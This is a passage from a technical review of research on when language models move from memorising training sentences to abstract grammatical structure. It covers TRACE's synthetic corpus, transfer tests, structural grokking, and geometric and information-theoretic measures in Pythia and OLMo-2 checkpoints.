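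*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) dates the main change much later. The researchers applied ten kinds of grammatical transformation, including the passive and the question, to sentences such as "The scientist discovered the formula". At checkpoints of Pythia-410M, they averaged the last layer's hidden states over tokens and measured the distance between each sentence and its transformed version. The average distance grew through training, rising sharply around step 64,000. The differences between original and transformed sentences also formed separate clusters for different transformations, which suggests some regularity across wordings.

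Pythia models process about 2 million tokens per step, so step 64,000 falls at roughly 130 billion tokens, more than thirty times as late as the point where Pythia-1B passed 90 per cent on agreement. The two studies probably measured different things, since the difference in model size seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Chen and colleagues did not use a probe or correct their distances for vector length. If training doubled every vector, all the distances would double with no change in what the model encodes. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between unrelated sentences at the same checkpoint would show whether grammar's influence on the vectors had grown relative to that of everything else. Their interpretation of the rise is also unsettled, since one passage ties it to better next-word prediction and another denies a close link with prediction and points to reasoning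 tasks.

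## Small models trained on artificial sentences

When a model is trained on natural text, it is hard to tell why its scores rise during training. By the time a Pythia model handles agreement well, it has been trained on billions of tokens, and its exposure to common words, common constructions and repeated sentences has increased at the same time. Researchers can separate these factors by generating the corpus with a program. The program records the category and role of every word, and the researchers can set how often each word occurs and exclude chosen constructions from training.

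The models can also be tiny. Aljaafari and colleagues trained each of theirs in 21 to 34 minutes on a single graphics card, so they could repeat every run with at least five random seeds and take measurements every 500 steps. Their study, TRACE, is perhaps the most direct attempt to find the moment when sentence representations change from memorisation to abstraction.

### A corpus with every role known

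ABSynth, the generator behind TRACE, starts from a frame, which is a type of event together with the participants it needs. A transfer frame, for example, needs an agent, an action and a theme (the thing that changes hands). The program puts these parts in a grammatical order and fills each with a word from the matching list. The words are labels, so a simple sentence reads "noun2 verb3 noun5". *TRACE*, a companion paper on the software (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), gives the longer example "noun139 transitive_verb8s noun40 preposition4 location2", in which noun139 is the agent, noun40 the patient and location2 the place. The model receives each label as one arbitrary symbol, so it can't use the shared letters "noun" to group noun139 with noun40 and has to learn that they belong together from the contexts in which they appear.

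The lexicon has 9,000 words, 2,780 of them nouns. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies in natural languages roughly do:

p(word of rank i) ∝ 1 / i^1.05

The tenth word in a list is therefore about eleven times rarer than the first. ABSynth also makes some words occur together more often than others, and it controls how predictable each position is. Positions where the grammar nearly determines the word have an entropy of 0.5 to 1.5 bits, while optional modifiers have 3.0 to 4.5 bits. An entropy of four bits corresponds to a choice between sixteen equally likely words.

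For the main experiments, the researchers generated 25,000 sentences and used 80 per cent of them for training. They trained three models with one, two and three layers and hidden states of 64, 96 and 128 numbers to predict the next token. Each model went through the training sentences 500 times. This is more than the 6 to 42 passes suggested by a common rule of thumb about data and model size, because the researchers wanted to leave time for late changes such as grokking. With 128 sentences per step, one pass takes about 156 steps, so by step 5,000 a model has been trained on every sentence about 32 times.

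### Four expected signals

Aljaafari and colleagues expected abstraction to emerge in a fairly sharp transition, marked by four changes at about the same time. The intrinsic dimension of the hidden states would rise and then level off. The curvature of the loss would spike briefly. Parts of speech and semantic roles would become much easier to decode from the hidden states, and the model's output would conform to them more often. Mutual information between the input and the hidden states would fall as the model discarded wording and kept structure.

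Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies locally. Points on a curled sheet of paper have three coordinates each but an intrinsic dimension of two, because movement along the sheet is possible in only two independent directions. TRACE estimates intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, a method that needs only the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and second nearest neighbour (r₂).

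ID = 1 / mean of log(r₂ / r₁), taken over all vectors

In a space of many dimensions, volume grows quickly with distance from a point, so the second neighbour tends to be hardly further away than the first, and the ratio of their distances is close to 1. A mean log ratio of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10, and 0.25 gives a dimension of 4. The researchers averaged the dimension over layers to get one number per checkpoint.

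Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move away from their current values. Researchers often associate sharp minima, where a small change in the weights ruins the predictions, with overfitting to the training data, and flat ones with generalisation. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix H, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues λᵢ give the curvature along its main directions. Their sum is the trace, Tr(H). Effective rank describes how evenly the curvature spreads over directions:

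r = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = |λᵢ| / Σ |λⱼ|

It is 4 if four directions share the curvature equally and 1 if a single direction has all of it. (Researchers also apply effective rank to hidden states, where it describes the vectors and not the loss.) Aljaafari and colleagues combined trace and effective rank in a curvature score:

C(H) = Tr(H) / √r

With a trace of 100, the score is 50 if the curvature is spread equally over four directions and 100 if it all lies in one. The researchers estimated only the largest eigenvalues because the full matrix has as many rows as the model has weights.

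To track categories, they fitted probes to the hidden states and recorded the average probability the probes assigned to each part of speech and role. They also scored the model's output by category, so any noun counted as correct where a noun was expected.

### Where the curves crossed

In all three models the curvature score began high and then fell, while intrinsic dimension rose and levelled off. Aljaafari and colleagues plotted the two together and treated the point where the curves crossed as the onset of abstraction. In the three-layer model the curves crossed at about step 5,000, and the curvature score collapsed quickly. In the one-layer model the curves were noisier and crossed only after step 30,000, and intrinsic dimension levelled off at a lower value. The two-layer model showed a similar transition, but its curvature score spiked repeatedly throughout training.

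The probe readings shifted at around the same time. In the three-layer model, they stayed steady at the lowest layer, dipped and became erratic at the middle layer, and rose at the top layer. The researchers interpret this as abstract features moving to higher layers. In the two-layer model, the readings at the two layers changed more in step.

The models' output soon settled on words of the right category, but the probe results kept changing long afterwards. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that surface statistics are enough for this early success and that deeper abstraction develops later in the hidden states.

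They then removed parts of the network to see what the pattern depended on. Removing the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, made curvature more erratic but did not change when the transition happened. With a single attention head, the one-layer model changed later and reached a lower dimension, while the larger models had smaller but more frequent spikes. Because the general pattern remained after each change, the researchers concluded that abstraction is a fundamental property of how transformers learn from sequences.

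The estimates of mutual information varied widely between checkpoints and didn't consistently follow the other measures, so the researchers moved them to an appendix. If Nikolaou and colleagues' proof applies to these models, the last hidden state contains full information about the input throughout training, so there may have been no fall in mutual information to detect.

### Does the crossing mark abstraction?

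A shift from memorisation to abstraction should begin with memorisation, but none of the signals that Aljaafari and colleagues tracked measures verbatim recall. The closest measure is in an appendix, which reports the share of sequences that each model matched exactly at one point after the transition. This was 84 per cent for the one-layer model and 98 per cent for the other two. The researchers don't state whether these sequences came from the training set. If the sentences were new, the figures would be very surprising, because a model that knew the grammar and the frequency of every word would still have to guess which of 2,780 nouns came next.

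The reported perplexities are just as surprising. Perplexity is 1 for a model that always predicts the right word with certainty, and 2 for one that always splits its probability equally between the right word and one other. If even the most predictable positions have half a bit of entropy, as ABSynth's settings specify, a model that had learned the generator's probabilities perfectly but had not seen the sentences could not get below about 1.4. The three-layer model reached 1.07. Padding symbols, which fill short sentences up to a fixed length, would lower the average if the researchers counted them, but they can't explain the exact matches. The most likely explanation is that the models were reproducing memorised training sentences, even after they had supposedly shifted to abstraction.

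Separate curves for training sentences and new sentences from the same generator would show whether the model had memorised its training data. The software can check for memorisation by comparing the loss landscape on training and validation data, but Aljaafari and colleagues report no results from that comparison.

The crossing also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because a curvature score and a number of dimensions have no common unit. For example, if the intrinsic dimension stays at 20 and the curvature score starts at 160 and halves every 5,000 steps, the curves cross at step 15,000. Dividing the score by four moves the crossing to step 5,000 without changing the model. Measuring the loss in bits instead of natural logarithms would also move the crossing, because it multiplies every eigenvalue by 1.44. If the scale is the same for all models, the earlier crossing could still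 mean that the three-layer model changes sooner than the one-layer model, but it would not be evidence that the change is abstraction.

The curvature score also lacks a consistent interpretation. Aljaafari and colleagues take a low effective rank as a sign of abstraction and a high curvature score as a possible sign of memorisation. But the score divides the trace by the square root of the effective rank, so lowering the effective rank raises the score. Suppose the trace falls from 100 to 50 while the effective rank falls from 16 to 4. By their reading, both changes indicate abstraction, but the score stays at 25.

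Intrinsic dimension is no easier to interpret. In the software paper, Aljaafari and colleagues report another run of a two-layer model, in which average dimension fell from 18 at step 500 to 12 at step 2,000, then climbed to 25 by step 10,000. The main study had predicted that it would start low and rise. They explain the early fall as excessive compression and the recovery as a move towards more complex linguistic understanding. If a fall and a rise can both count as progress towards abstraction, interpreting the measure requires independent evidence about what the hidden states encode. The same paper describes the early peak and decline in curvature as common in randomly initialised networks. Training a model on the same sentences with their words shuffled would be a useful control. If the curves still crossed, the crossing could not be due to learning sentence structure.

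The probes were meant to supply independent evidence, but their readings are average probabilities, which are not compared with the correct labels. A reading for agents can rise just because the probe predicts an agent more often. The appendix does compare predictions with labels for the finished three-layer model. An agent is present in 268,576 of what seem to be 279,984 examples, or 95.9 per cent. The probe's positive predictions for agents are right 95.9 per cent of the time and it misses no agents, the same scores it would get by predicting an agent every time. The result for patients is slightly more informative. At the top layer, the probe's positive predictions are right 66 per cent of the time, while 54 per cent of examples have a patient. But patients and transitive verbs occur in the same number of examples, so detecting the verb may be enough to produce this result.

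All these counts are multiples of 16, the maximum sentence length, which suggests that the labels apply to whole sentences. A good score would then mean that one could tell from a vector whether the sentence has an agent, but not which noun is the agent. The researchers also seem to have fitted the probes on the finished model and applied them to earlier checkpoints. If so, the dip at the middle layer could have arisen just because the relevant directions rotated during training.

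Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. They found that hidden states keep changing after the output has settled, and that the timing varies with model size. Connecting those changes to abstraction requires a test that a model can pass only by using structure independently of particular words.

### Transfer to new words

One such test replaces the whole vocabulary and checks whether earlier training still helps. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) used translation between artificial languages for this test. The source language imitates English grammar, and the target language writes each event as a predicate followed by its participants. A sentence with a subject, a verb and two objects becomes PREDICATE ( AGENT, THEME, RECIPIENT ), and each source word has a fixed counterpart in the target language.

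Tasks A and B have the same grammar but almost no words in common. The training set for B contains too little for a model to learn the whole grammar. It nests clauses at most two deep, for instance, while one of the test sets nests them up to twelve deep, in the manner of "Emma said that Noah thought that …". If training on A first improves the results on B, the model must have learned something from A that does not depend on A's words. The gain is

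Δ(A ⇒ B) = accuracy on B after training on A and then B − accuracy after training on B alone

Practice at translation might help by itself, so An and colleagues added a control, task C, which uses the words of A but reverses the word order in the target language's rules. They tested T5-Base, a model with separate parts for reading and writing text, and GPT-2 Medium, both already trained on large amounts of natural text. They also tested versions with random starting weights. The table gives exact-match accuracy on B, in per cent.

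| Model | B alone | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| T5-Base, random start | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium, random start | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

A helped the pretrained models a great deal and C did not, which is good evidence that the models had learned a grammar they could apply to other words. This knowledge was also fairly concentrated, as only about a dozen of the 432 attention heads in T5-Base, mostly in the middle layers, had a large effect on the transferred task.

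To see when this knowledge developed, An and colleagues saved T5-Base every 1,000 steps during training on A. They tested each checkpoint on held-out examples of A, then trained it further on B and tested it there. The model reached 90 per cent of its best performance about 48,000 steps earlier on A than on B. They describe this as a two-stage process, "memorize-then-abstract".

"Memorize" is a misleading name for the early stage, because that stage was measured on examples of A held out from training. A model that translates these correctly has learned more than a list of training sentences, and may even have learned a general rule for nouns that so far works only for the nouns of A. The gap of 48,000 steps is therefore between knowledge that works for one vocabulary and knowledge that transfers to another. Part of the gap could also come from the difficulty of the tests. Sentences nested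 twelve deep in new words are hard to translate, so a model that was learning a single thing all along might still pass 90 per cent later on the harder test.

An and colleagues' models with random starting weights got more than 98 per cent of the held-out examples of task A right, but gained almost nothing on task B. An and colleagues conclude that broad pretraining is critical for abstraction. Another possibility is that pretraining helps with the words themselves. A pretrained model begins task B with vectors that already group nouns with nouns, while a model with a random start has learned nothing about words that task A never used. TRACE's models also had random starting weights, and Aljaafari and colleagues tested them only on words from their training vocabulary, so high accuracy by category does not show that the knowledge would transfer to new words.

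### When two rules fit the same training sentences

Another way to test for structure is to write a training set that fits two rules equally well, one based on word order and the other on syntax. A standard example is turning statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?". It can move either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule) to get this question. The two rules give different results on the test sentences. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?".

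Kabir Ahuja and colleagues explain in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) that researchers train models from scratch for this test because a pretrained model may already favour one of the rules.

Jackson Petty and Robert Frank found a strong preference for the linear rule in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021). They attributed the success of transformers on grammatical benchmarks to large training sets rather than any bias in the architecture towards syntax. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), by Murty, Sharma and colleagues, showed that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. Murty's team trained models for 300,000 steps, long after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had levelled off. Average accuracy on the test sentences for questions was below 40 per cent at the point where the earlier researchers would have stopped, and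 approached 90 per cent by the end. On a similar task about verb tense, it rose from below 50 per cent to nearly 80 over the same period. The team called this structural grokking, after the term for delayed generalisation on arithmetic.

Murty and colleagues trained models with 2 to 10 layers, and those of medium depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. They also measured how closely each model's internal computation resembled one that combines words step by step along a tree. Medium-depth models scored highest on this measure too. But in all the models, including those that failed the test of the hierarchical rule, the trees that best fitted the computation came close to the correct syntax. A model can have roughly the right sentence structure in its hidden states and still apply the wrong rule, so a successful probe for structure is not enough to tell which rule the model uses.

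Before the change, Murty and colleagues' models could already turn new sentences of the familiar kind into questions, so they had learned a rule, although it was the wrong one. Murty and colleagues nonetheless describe the change as a gradual shift from memorisation to generalisation. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, distinguish structural grokking, in which a model moves from one rule to another, from grokking on arithmetic, in which it moves from stored answers to a rule.

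Qin and colleagues also found what makes a model prefer the hierarchical rule. Besides questions, the standard training set includes statements that the model only has to repeat. Some of these are centre-embedded, meaning that a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in the sentence about the unicorn who doesn't sing. The researchers kept all the questions but varied the statements, and trained 50 models with different random seeds on each version. Every model scored 100 per cent on familiar kinds of question. None of the 50 models trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, but most of those trained with only centre-embedded statements to copy did.

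A possible reason that copying statements teaches these models to form questions is that they learn to predict every next word, including the words of the statement. When a clause comes between a subject and its verb, a model must keep track of the subject to predict the verb, because the nearest noun is a poor guide. This explanation fits Ahuja and colleagues' finding, which Qin and colleagues cite, that models generalise hierarchically only when they learn to predict text. The transfer from copying statements to forming questions is also a sign of abstraction, since the models use the same structure for both tasks.

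Mixed training sets made the outcome unpredictable. Qin and colleagues measured instability as the average change in test accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, so a run that alternated between 20 and 80 per cent would score 0.6. The stable runs settled on one of the rules and ended near 0 or 100 per cent, while others swung between the rules throughout training. Accuracy on familiar kinds of question did not reflect these differences. According to Qin and colleagues, structural grokking requires competition between rules. If the training data clearly favour one rule, the model learns it without a delay.

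They also varied the number of different syntax trees among the copied statements, keeping the number of statements at 50,000. For example, "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable but the models did not settle on a general rule. With about 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable, and with 50 or more it reliably produced the hierarchical rule.

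Qin and colleagues say that the models trained on fewer than five trees memorised, but these models learned more than individual sentences. They applied the hierarchical rule correctly to trees they had seen in training and failed on new ones. Their knowledge of a tree is abstract in that it holds when the words change, but it is still item-specific if each tree counts as an item. Whether such a model has memorised or abstracted depends on whether the test varies the words or the trees.

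A model trained on a corpus with several levels of structure may learn them in separate steps, so abstraction need not have a single onset. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from trees and controlled how far apart two symbols could be and still depend on each other. During training, their models learned dependencies over increasingly long distances, one level of the tree at a time.

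### From artificial to natural text

Artificial corpora are useful for finding causes. Qin and colleagues changed only the copied statements, so those statements must have caused the change of rule. Researchers can rarely do this with a large model, because they would have to train it again for each version of the corpus.

The timing is much less likely to carry over. TRACE's models saw each sentence 500 times, and Qin and colleagues used a vocabulary of 72 words. As with grokking on arithmetic, a memorisation stage in such models may result from repetition that is rare in natural text. The transfer effect also appeared when An and colleagues repeated their test with natural sentences. T5-Base's score on a measure of overlap with the correct text rose from 24.0 to 35.1 after training on the related task, and to 26.2 after the control. However, T5-Base had already been trained on large amounts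 of natural text.

Natural sentences do not come with role labels either. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests pretrained models for role information using a dataset that expresses roles as questions and answers, such as "Who took a walk?" for the agent. These labels attach a role to a particular participant, which TRACE's whole-sentence labels apparently did not.

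Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, have since studied roles in large language models more directly. They compared pairs of minimally different sentences to identify the connected components (circuits) that affected how the models handled roles, then tracked these circuits through training. As few as 28 components accounted for 89 to 92 per cent of the measured effect. The circuits were refined gradually, whereas the same researchers had reported sharp transitions for TRACE. The two studies measured different things, so both descriptions may be right for their own models. But the crossing curves in a three-layer model are no reason to expect a sudden change in a large one.

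## The geometry of representations in large open models

Studies of large models in training often use EleutherAI's Pythia or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2, because the developers of both released many checkpoints. Unlike probes, geometric measurements don't need labelled data. Researchers run thousands of texts through each checkpoint and describe the cloud of points that the hidden states form, particularly how many directions it fills and how evenly. They hope the cloud will have a different shape when a model is storing particular texts than when it is learning structure that texts share.

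### What the spread of vectors can show

The covariance matrix summarises the shape of such a cloud. Let F be a table with one row for each of M sentences and one column for each hidden unit, with each column's mean already subtracted. The covariance matrix is then

S = FᵀF / M

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the main directions in which the representations spread, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. Dividing λᵢ by the sum of the eigenvalues gives that direction's share of the variance, pᵢ. Effective rank, which TRACE applied to the curvature of the loss, combines these shares into a single number, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

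If two directions have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, the effective rank is 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.38, although describing each vector still takes two numbers. Doubling the length of every vector leaves the shares, and therefore the effective rank, unchanged. This avoids one weakness of Chen and colleagues' distances between sentences, which depend on vector length.

Eigenvalue decay is another way to describe how variance is spread across directions. Researchers sort the directions from the largest variance to the smallest and measure how quickly the variance falls. In language models, this decay roughly follows a power law, with the variance of direction i proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A larger α means the first few directions hold more of the variance, which usually goes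 with a lower effective rank.

Neither number depends on which sentence each point represents. For example, four sentences could be at the corners of a square: "The dog chased the cat", "The nurse thanked the pilot" and the passive of each. The horizontal axis separates the two events, and the vertical axis separates active from passive. If the two sentences about the dog swap places, the vertical axis no longer corresponds to a grammatical difference. The set of four points is unchanged, so the covariance matrix and effective rank are too. A change in effective rank during training shows that the cloud of points has changed shape, but researchers need other evidence to say what the model has learned.

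### Collapse, expansion and compression

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured both quantities throughout training. They ran 15,000 sequences of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, and took the last token's hidden state at the last layer. Each vector therefore represents a passage, which may end mid-sentence, and the model converts that vector directly into next-token probabilities.

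The loss fell fairly steadily, but the geometry went through three phases. At first the effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. In the second phase, which the researchers call entropy-seeking, the rank grew to two or three times its low point. In the third, which they call compression-seeking, the rank fell again as variance became concentrated in the leading directions. The pattern held across text samples, sequence lengths and layers, and in models from 160 million to 12 billion weights. OLMo-2 7B seemed to begin further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

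The collapse coincided with very poor output. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2 7B continued one prompt by describing a sky as "dark, dark, dark", repeating the word until the output ended. Other prompts produced similar loops.

Other researchers have found much the same sequence. According to *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), effective rank in three Pythia models collapsed within the first 128 steps and then partly recovered. In the 2.8-billion-weight model, it later fell by only 7 per cent, from 520 to 484, between steps 100,000 and 143,000. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a drop, a recovery and a late fall in another measure of dimension in Pythia-1.4B. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes expansion and compression at different times in different layers, so the compression phase may not have a single date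 even within one model.

The late compression is also unlikely to mark the start of grammatical abstraction. Step 100,000 of a Pythia run comes after about 200 billion tokens, whereas the smaller Pythia-1B had learned most subject-verb agreement after about 4 billion in Bayazit and colleagues' tests.

### What n-gram agreement measures

Li and colleagues link the expansion to memorisation by comparing Pythia with an ∞-gram model, a baseline that uses only counts from Pythia's training text. To predict the word after "The dog chased the", the baseline searches the training text for that whole string and counts what follows it. If the string never occurs, the baseline drops the first word and searches for "dog chased the", and so on until it finds a match. For factual quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the researchers computed the rank correlation between the probabilities that Pythia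 and the baseline gave to the answers.

In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights, this agreement rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Li and colleagues conclude that during the expansion, models learn short-range statistics of their training text, which they call distributional memorisation.

Agreeing with the baseline's counts is very different from recalling particular sentences. If the training text contains "chased the cat" nine times and "chased the postman" once, a model that agrees with the counts will prefer "cat", and reciting the sentence about the postman would lower its agreement. Recitation and agreement would coincide when the baseline matched a string so long that it occurred only once, but such matches must have been rare here. The baseline used four tokens or fewer in 72 per cent of cases and more than eight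 in only 1.3 per cent. Grammar also shapes the counts, because nouns often follow "the". A model that had learned the category of nouns would therefore agree with the baseline better than an untrained one, even if it had stored no strings.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for much longer and then jumped at about the time n-gram agreement levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA requires models to combine information from across a long question, and that models learn to do this during compression.

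But quiz answers are also item-specific knowledge. Without a supporting passage, a model can name the author of a novel only if it has retained that fact from training. The jump could show that the model was storing more facts, or retrieving them better, rather than moving from memorisation to abstraction. The scoring may also exaggerate how sudden the jump was. If an answer has four tokens and the chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of getting them all right rises from 6 to 66 per cent. This effect is weaker for multiple-choice questions.

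Li and colleagues also tested how much the directions with the most variance matter by removing the top ten from Pythia-1B's hidden states. Accuracy on SciQ barely changed, going from 83.8 to 84.9 per cent. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 22.5 per cent, about chance for four options. They take this as support for measures that use all the directions. But effective rank weights each direction according to its variance, and the ten with the most variance were barely needed here. A model could therefore change greatly in the directions that matter for a task with little effect on its effective rank.

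Post-training also changes the geometry. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, effective rank rose during training on example instructions and responses, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects memorised instructions. They also trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on instructions and responses. Later checkpoints did better on new examples from the same dataset and worse on a different dataset. This shows a narrower fit to one kind of data, but doesn't show that the model could recite any of the instructions.

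### Expansion and compression without sentences

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues studied a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It multiplies an input x by a matrix θ to get a short vector θx, multiplies that vector by a second matrix W, and converts the result into probabilities for classes that stand for vocabulary tokens. Gradient descent adjusts θ and W to lower the usual loss.

The common classes separate from one another first. The space then expands as the model becomes more confident about them, and effective rank rises. The rare classes separate later. By then there are no unused directions for them, because the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the model reuses directions that already carry a lot of variance. For the strength σᵢ of direction i, the analysis gives

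rate of change of σᵢ = gᵢ σᵢ

where gᵢ depends on how well the direction fits the remaining errors. Strong directions therefore tend to grow fastest. (If gᵢ were the same for all of them, their shares would never change.) In the simulation, the leading direction pulled ahead after about 200 steps and effective rank fell.

The compression occurs only when some classes are more common than others and the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are classes. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has to fit into a few thousand dimensions. The compression disappeared when Li and colleagues made all classes equally common, gave the vectors enough dimensions, or replaced the usual loss with squared error.

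These controls make the toy model a plausible explanation of the geometry, but they weaken the link between the geometry and abstraction. The toy model has no sentences, word order or roles. The mathematical analysis assumes that learning about one input does not affect the output for another, which rules out generalisation between inputs. If expansion and compression can arise under those conditions, their appearance in Pythia is not evidence that Pythia has learned structure that sentences share. Li and colleagues describe their findings on real models as primarily correlational.

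### Surface form, meaning and categories

An earlier study, *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024), compared two kinds of dimension and found that they track different things. The researchers wrote an artificial grammar whose longest sentences have 17 words, 12 of them drawn from separate lists of 50. In the freest version, the program chose all 12 independently. In others, it chose them in fixed groups of two, three or four, so that, for instance, a particular adjective always came with a particular noun. Choosing words in pairs leaves six independent choices instead of twelve, while each word is still as common as before. The researchers also shuffled the words of every sentence to remove its meaning.

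The intrinsic dimension of the last token's hidden states, measured with TwoNN, was in the tens whatever the size of the model. Their linear dimension, the number of directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the variance, was in the thousands and grew in proportion to the number of hidden units. In Pythia, intrinsic dimension changed sharply at around training step 1,000, about when scores on language tasks began to rise.

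By the end of training, intrinsic dimension reflected how freely the words combined in meaningful sentences. Linear dimension reflected the variety of word strings throughout training, whether or not the strings made sense. Effective rank is also a linear measure, since it is computed from the covariance matrix. If it behaves the same way, Li and colleagues' phases may reflect the surface of the text more than its meaning. But shuffling destroys grammar as well as meaning, so we can't tell from Lee and colleagues' results which of the two intrinsic dimension follows.

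Dividing the variance by its source is more informative. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) separates differences between categories of token, between tokens in the same category, and between occurrences of the same token. The categories stay fixed across checkpoints, so regrouping can't explain a change in the shares. In OLMo-2, the share from differences between occurrences of the same token fell from 98.8 per cent at the start of training to 72.5 per cent, then rose to 80.3. The vectors thus came to depend much more on which token the model was reading, and afterwards the context regained some influence. The study finds five phases where Li and colleagues found three, which suggests that the number of phases depends on the measure.

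It also reports that an earlier version of its software loaded the finished Pythia-2.8B in place of all eight checkpoints without any error message. The flat curve was the only sign of the mistake. Claiming that a property stays constant through training therefore requires checking that the loaded checkpoints differ.

### Compression as forgetting

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes training as lossy compression, like saving a photograph as a JPEG. It draws on the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps the information about the input that helps to predict the output and discards the rest. In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed a version for neural networks in which training has two phases. The network first gains information about the output, then loses unnecessary information about the input.

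Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions. Conklin and colleagues scale every hidden state to length 1 and place 100 random reference points on the same sphere. They distribute each state over these points, giving more weight to the nearer ones, and average over all the states. The entropy of the result, H(Z), is high if the states point in many directions. They repeat this for the states of each token x separately, and compute

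I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σ p(x) H(Z | x)

Suppose there are four reference points and two equally common words, "dog" and "nurse", and each state is assigned entirely to its nearest point. If the states for "dog" divide evenly between the first two points and those for "nurse" between the other two, the overall entropy is 2 bits and the entropy for each word is 1 bit. The estimate is the difference, 1 bit, which is enough to tell the two words apart. If the states for both words spread evenly over all four points, all three entropies are 2 bits and the estimate is zero. Conklin and colleagues also divide by the largest possible entropy and average over layers. They use the following token as the output, and repeat the analysis with sequences of two, three and four tokens on each side.

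With 10,000 samples of web text, OLMo-2 7B followed the theory closely. Information about both input and output rose at first. Once the loss began to level off, information about the current token fell slowly while information about the next token held steady. With longer sequences, both kinds of information fell. The researchers suggest that input and output are hard to separate in running text, because each stretch is the output of the text before it and the input to the text after it.

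OLMo-2 32B behaved in the same way, but the 1-billion-weight model oscillated after the expansion and moved slowly away from the theoretical optimum. More of its measured information was about single tokens, and less about context, than in the larger models. Conklin and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain size to compress a given amount of data. Their Pythia results fit this only if the amount of data matters too, because Pythia-1.4B compressed while Pythia-6.9B was still expanding late in training. The researchers attribute this to Pythia's much smaller training set, which had about 7.5 per cent as many tokens as OLMo-2's.

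Li and colleagues, by contrast, found a compression phase in Pythia models of every size they tested. The two measurements need not agree, because one uses the last token at the last layer and the full covariance, including the lengths of the vectors, while the other uses every token at every layer and only the directions. Two studies that report that a model has begun to compress may therefore be describing different events.

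Forgetting can be consistent with Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that hidden states almost certainly keep all the information about the input, although the two seem to conflict. In the example of "dog" and "nurse", every state could be unique even when the estimate is zero. The estimate ignores the lengths of the vectors and describes each direction by its closeness to 100 points, in spaces of up to 5,120 dimensions, so it misses small differences that an exact method could use to recover the text. Conklin and colleagues say they aim only to produce estimates that are comparable between models, and don't claim to measure the true entropy of the hidden states. What they call forgetting is better understood as a rearrangement, after which the broad direction of a state depends less on the current token.

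Such a rearrangement could come from abstraction, if the model moved "dog" and "nurse" closer together because both are nouns. It could also come from memorisation. If the model began to give "dog" a very different state in every sentence it had memorised, the states for "dog" would scatter, H(Z | x) would rise and the estimate would fall. The measurement can't separate these two cases, but comparing training sentences with similar new ones might, if the states scattered only in the training sentences.

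Across 47 finished models from six families, the ratio of output information to input information correlated with average benchmark scores at 0.52. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing finished models, but the correlation doesn't show the order in which any one of them learned. Conklin and colleagues also note earlier findings that compression in simpler networks can depend on the type of non-linearity, and that networks can generalise without compression.

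### From categories to particular strings

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) report that models generalise first and memorise later. They trained very small transformers on artificial languages, where they could specify exactly what a model would predict if it knew the grammar but no particular sentences.

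The first language had 250 words in five categories of 50. A word from category M was always followed by one from N, and a word from P by one from Q. The remaining words were filler. Each combination of an M word with an N word occurred only once in the dataset, so the test sentences contained pairs that were absent from the training data.

The researchers averaged the input vectors of the M words and those of the P words, then fed the model vectors from the line between the two averages. These vectors did not belong to any word. By step 300, the largest model, with four layers and 128 dimensions, predicted N words when given vectors near the M end and Q words when given vectors near the P end. It had learned something about the whole region around the M words as well as about each word in it. This pattern had weakened by step 76,000 and later disappeared, so that even the exact average of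 the M words no longer led the model to predict N words.

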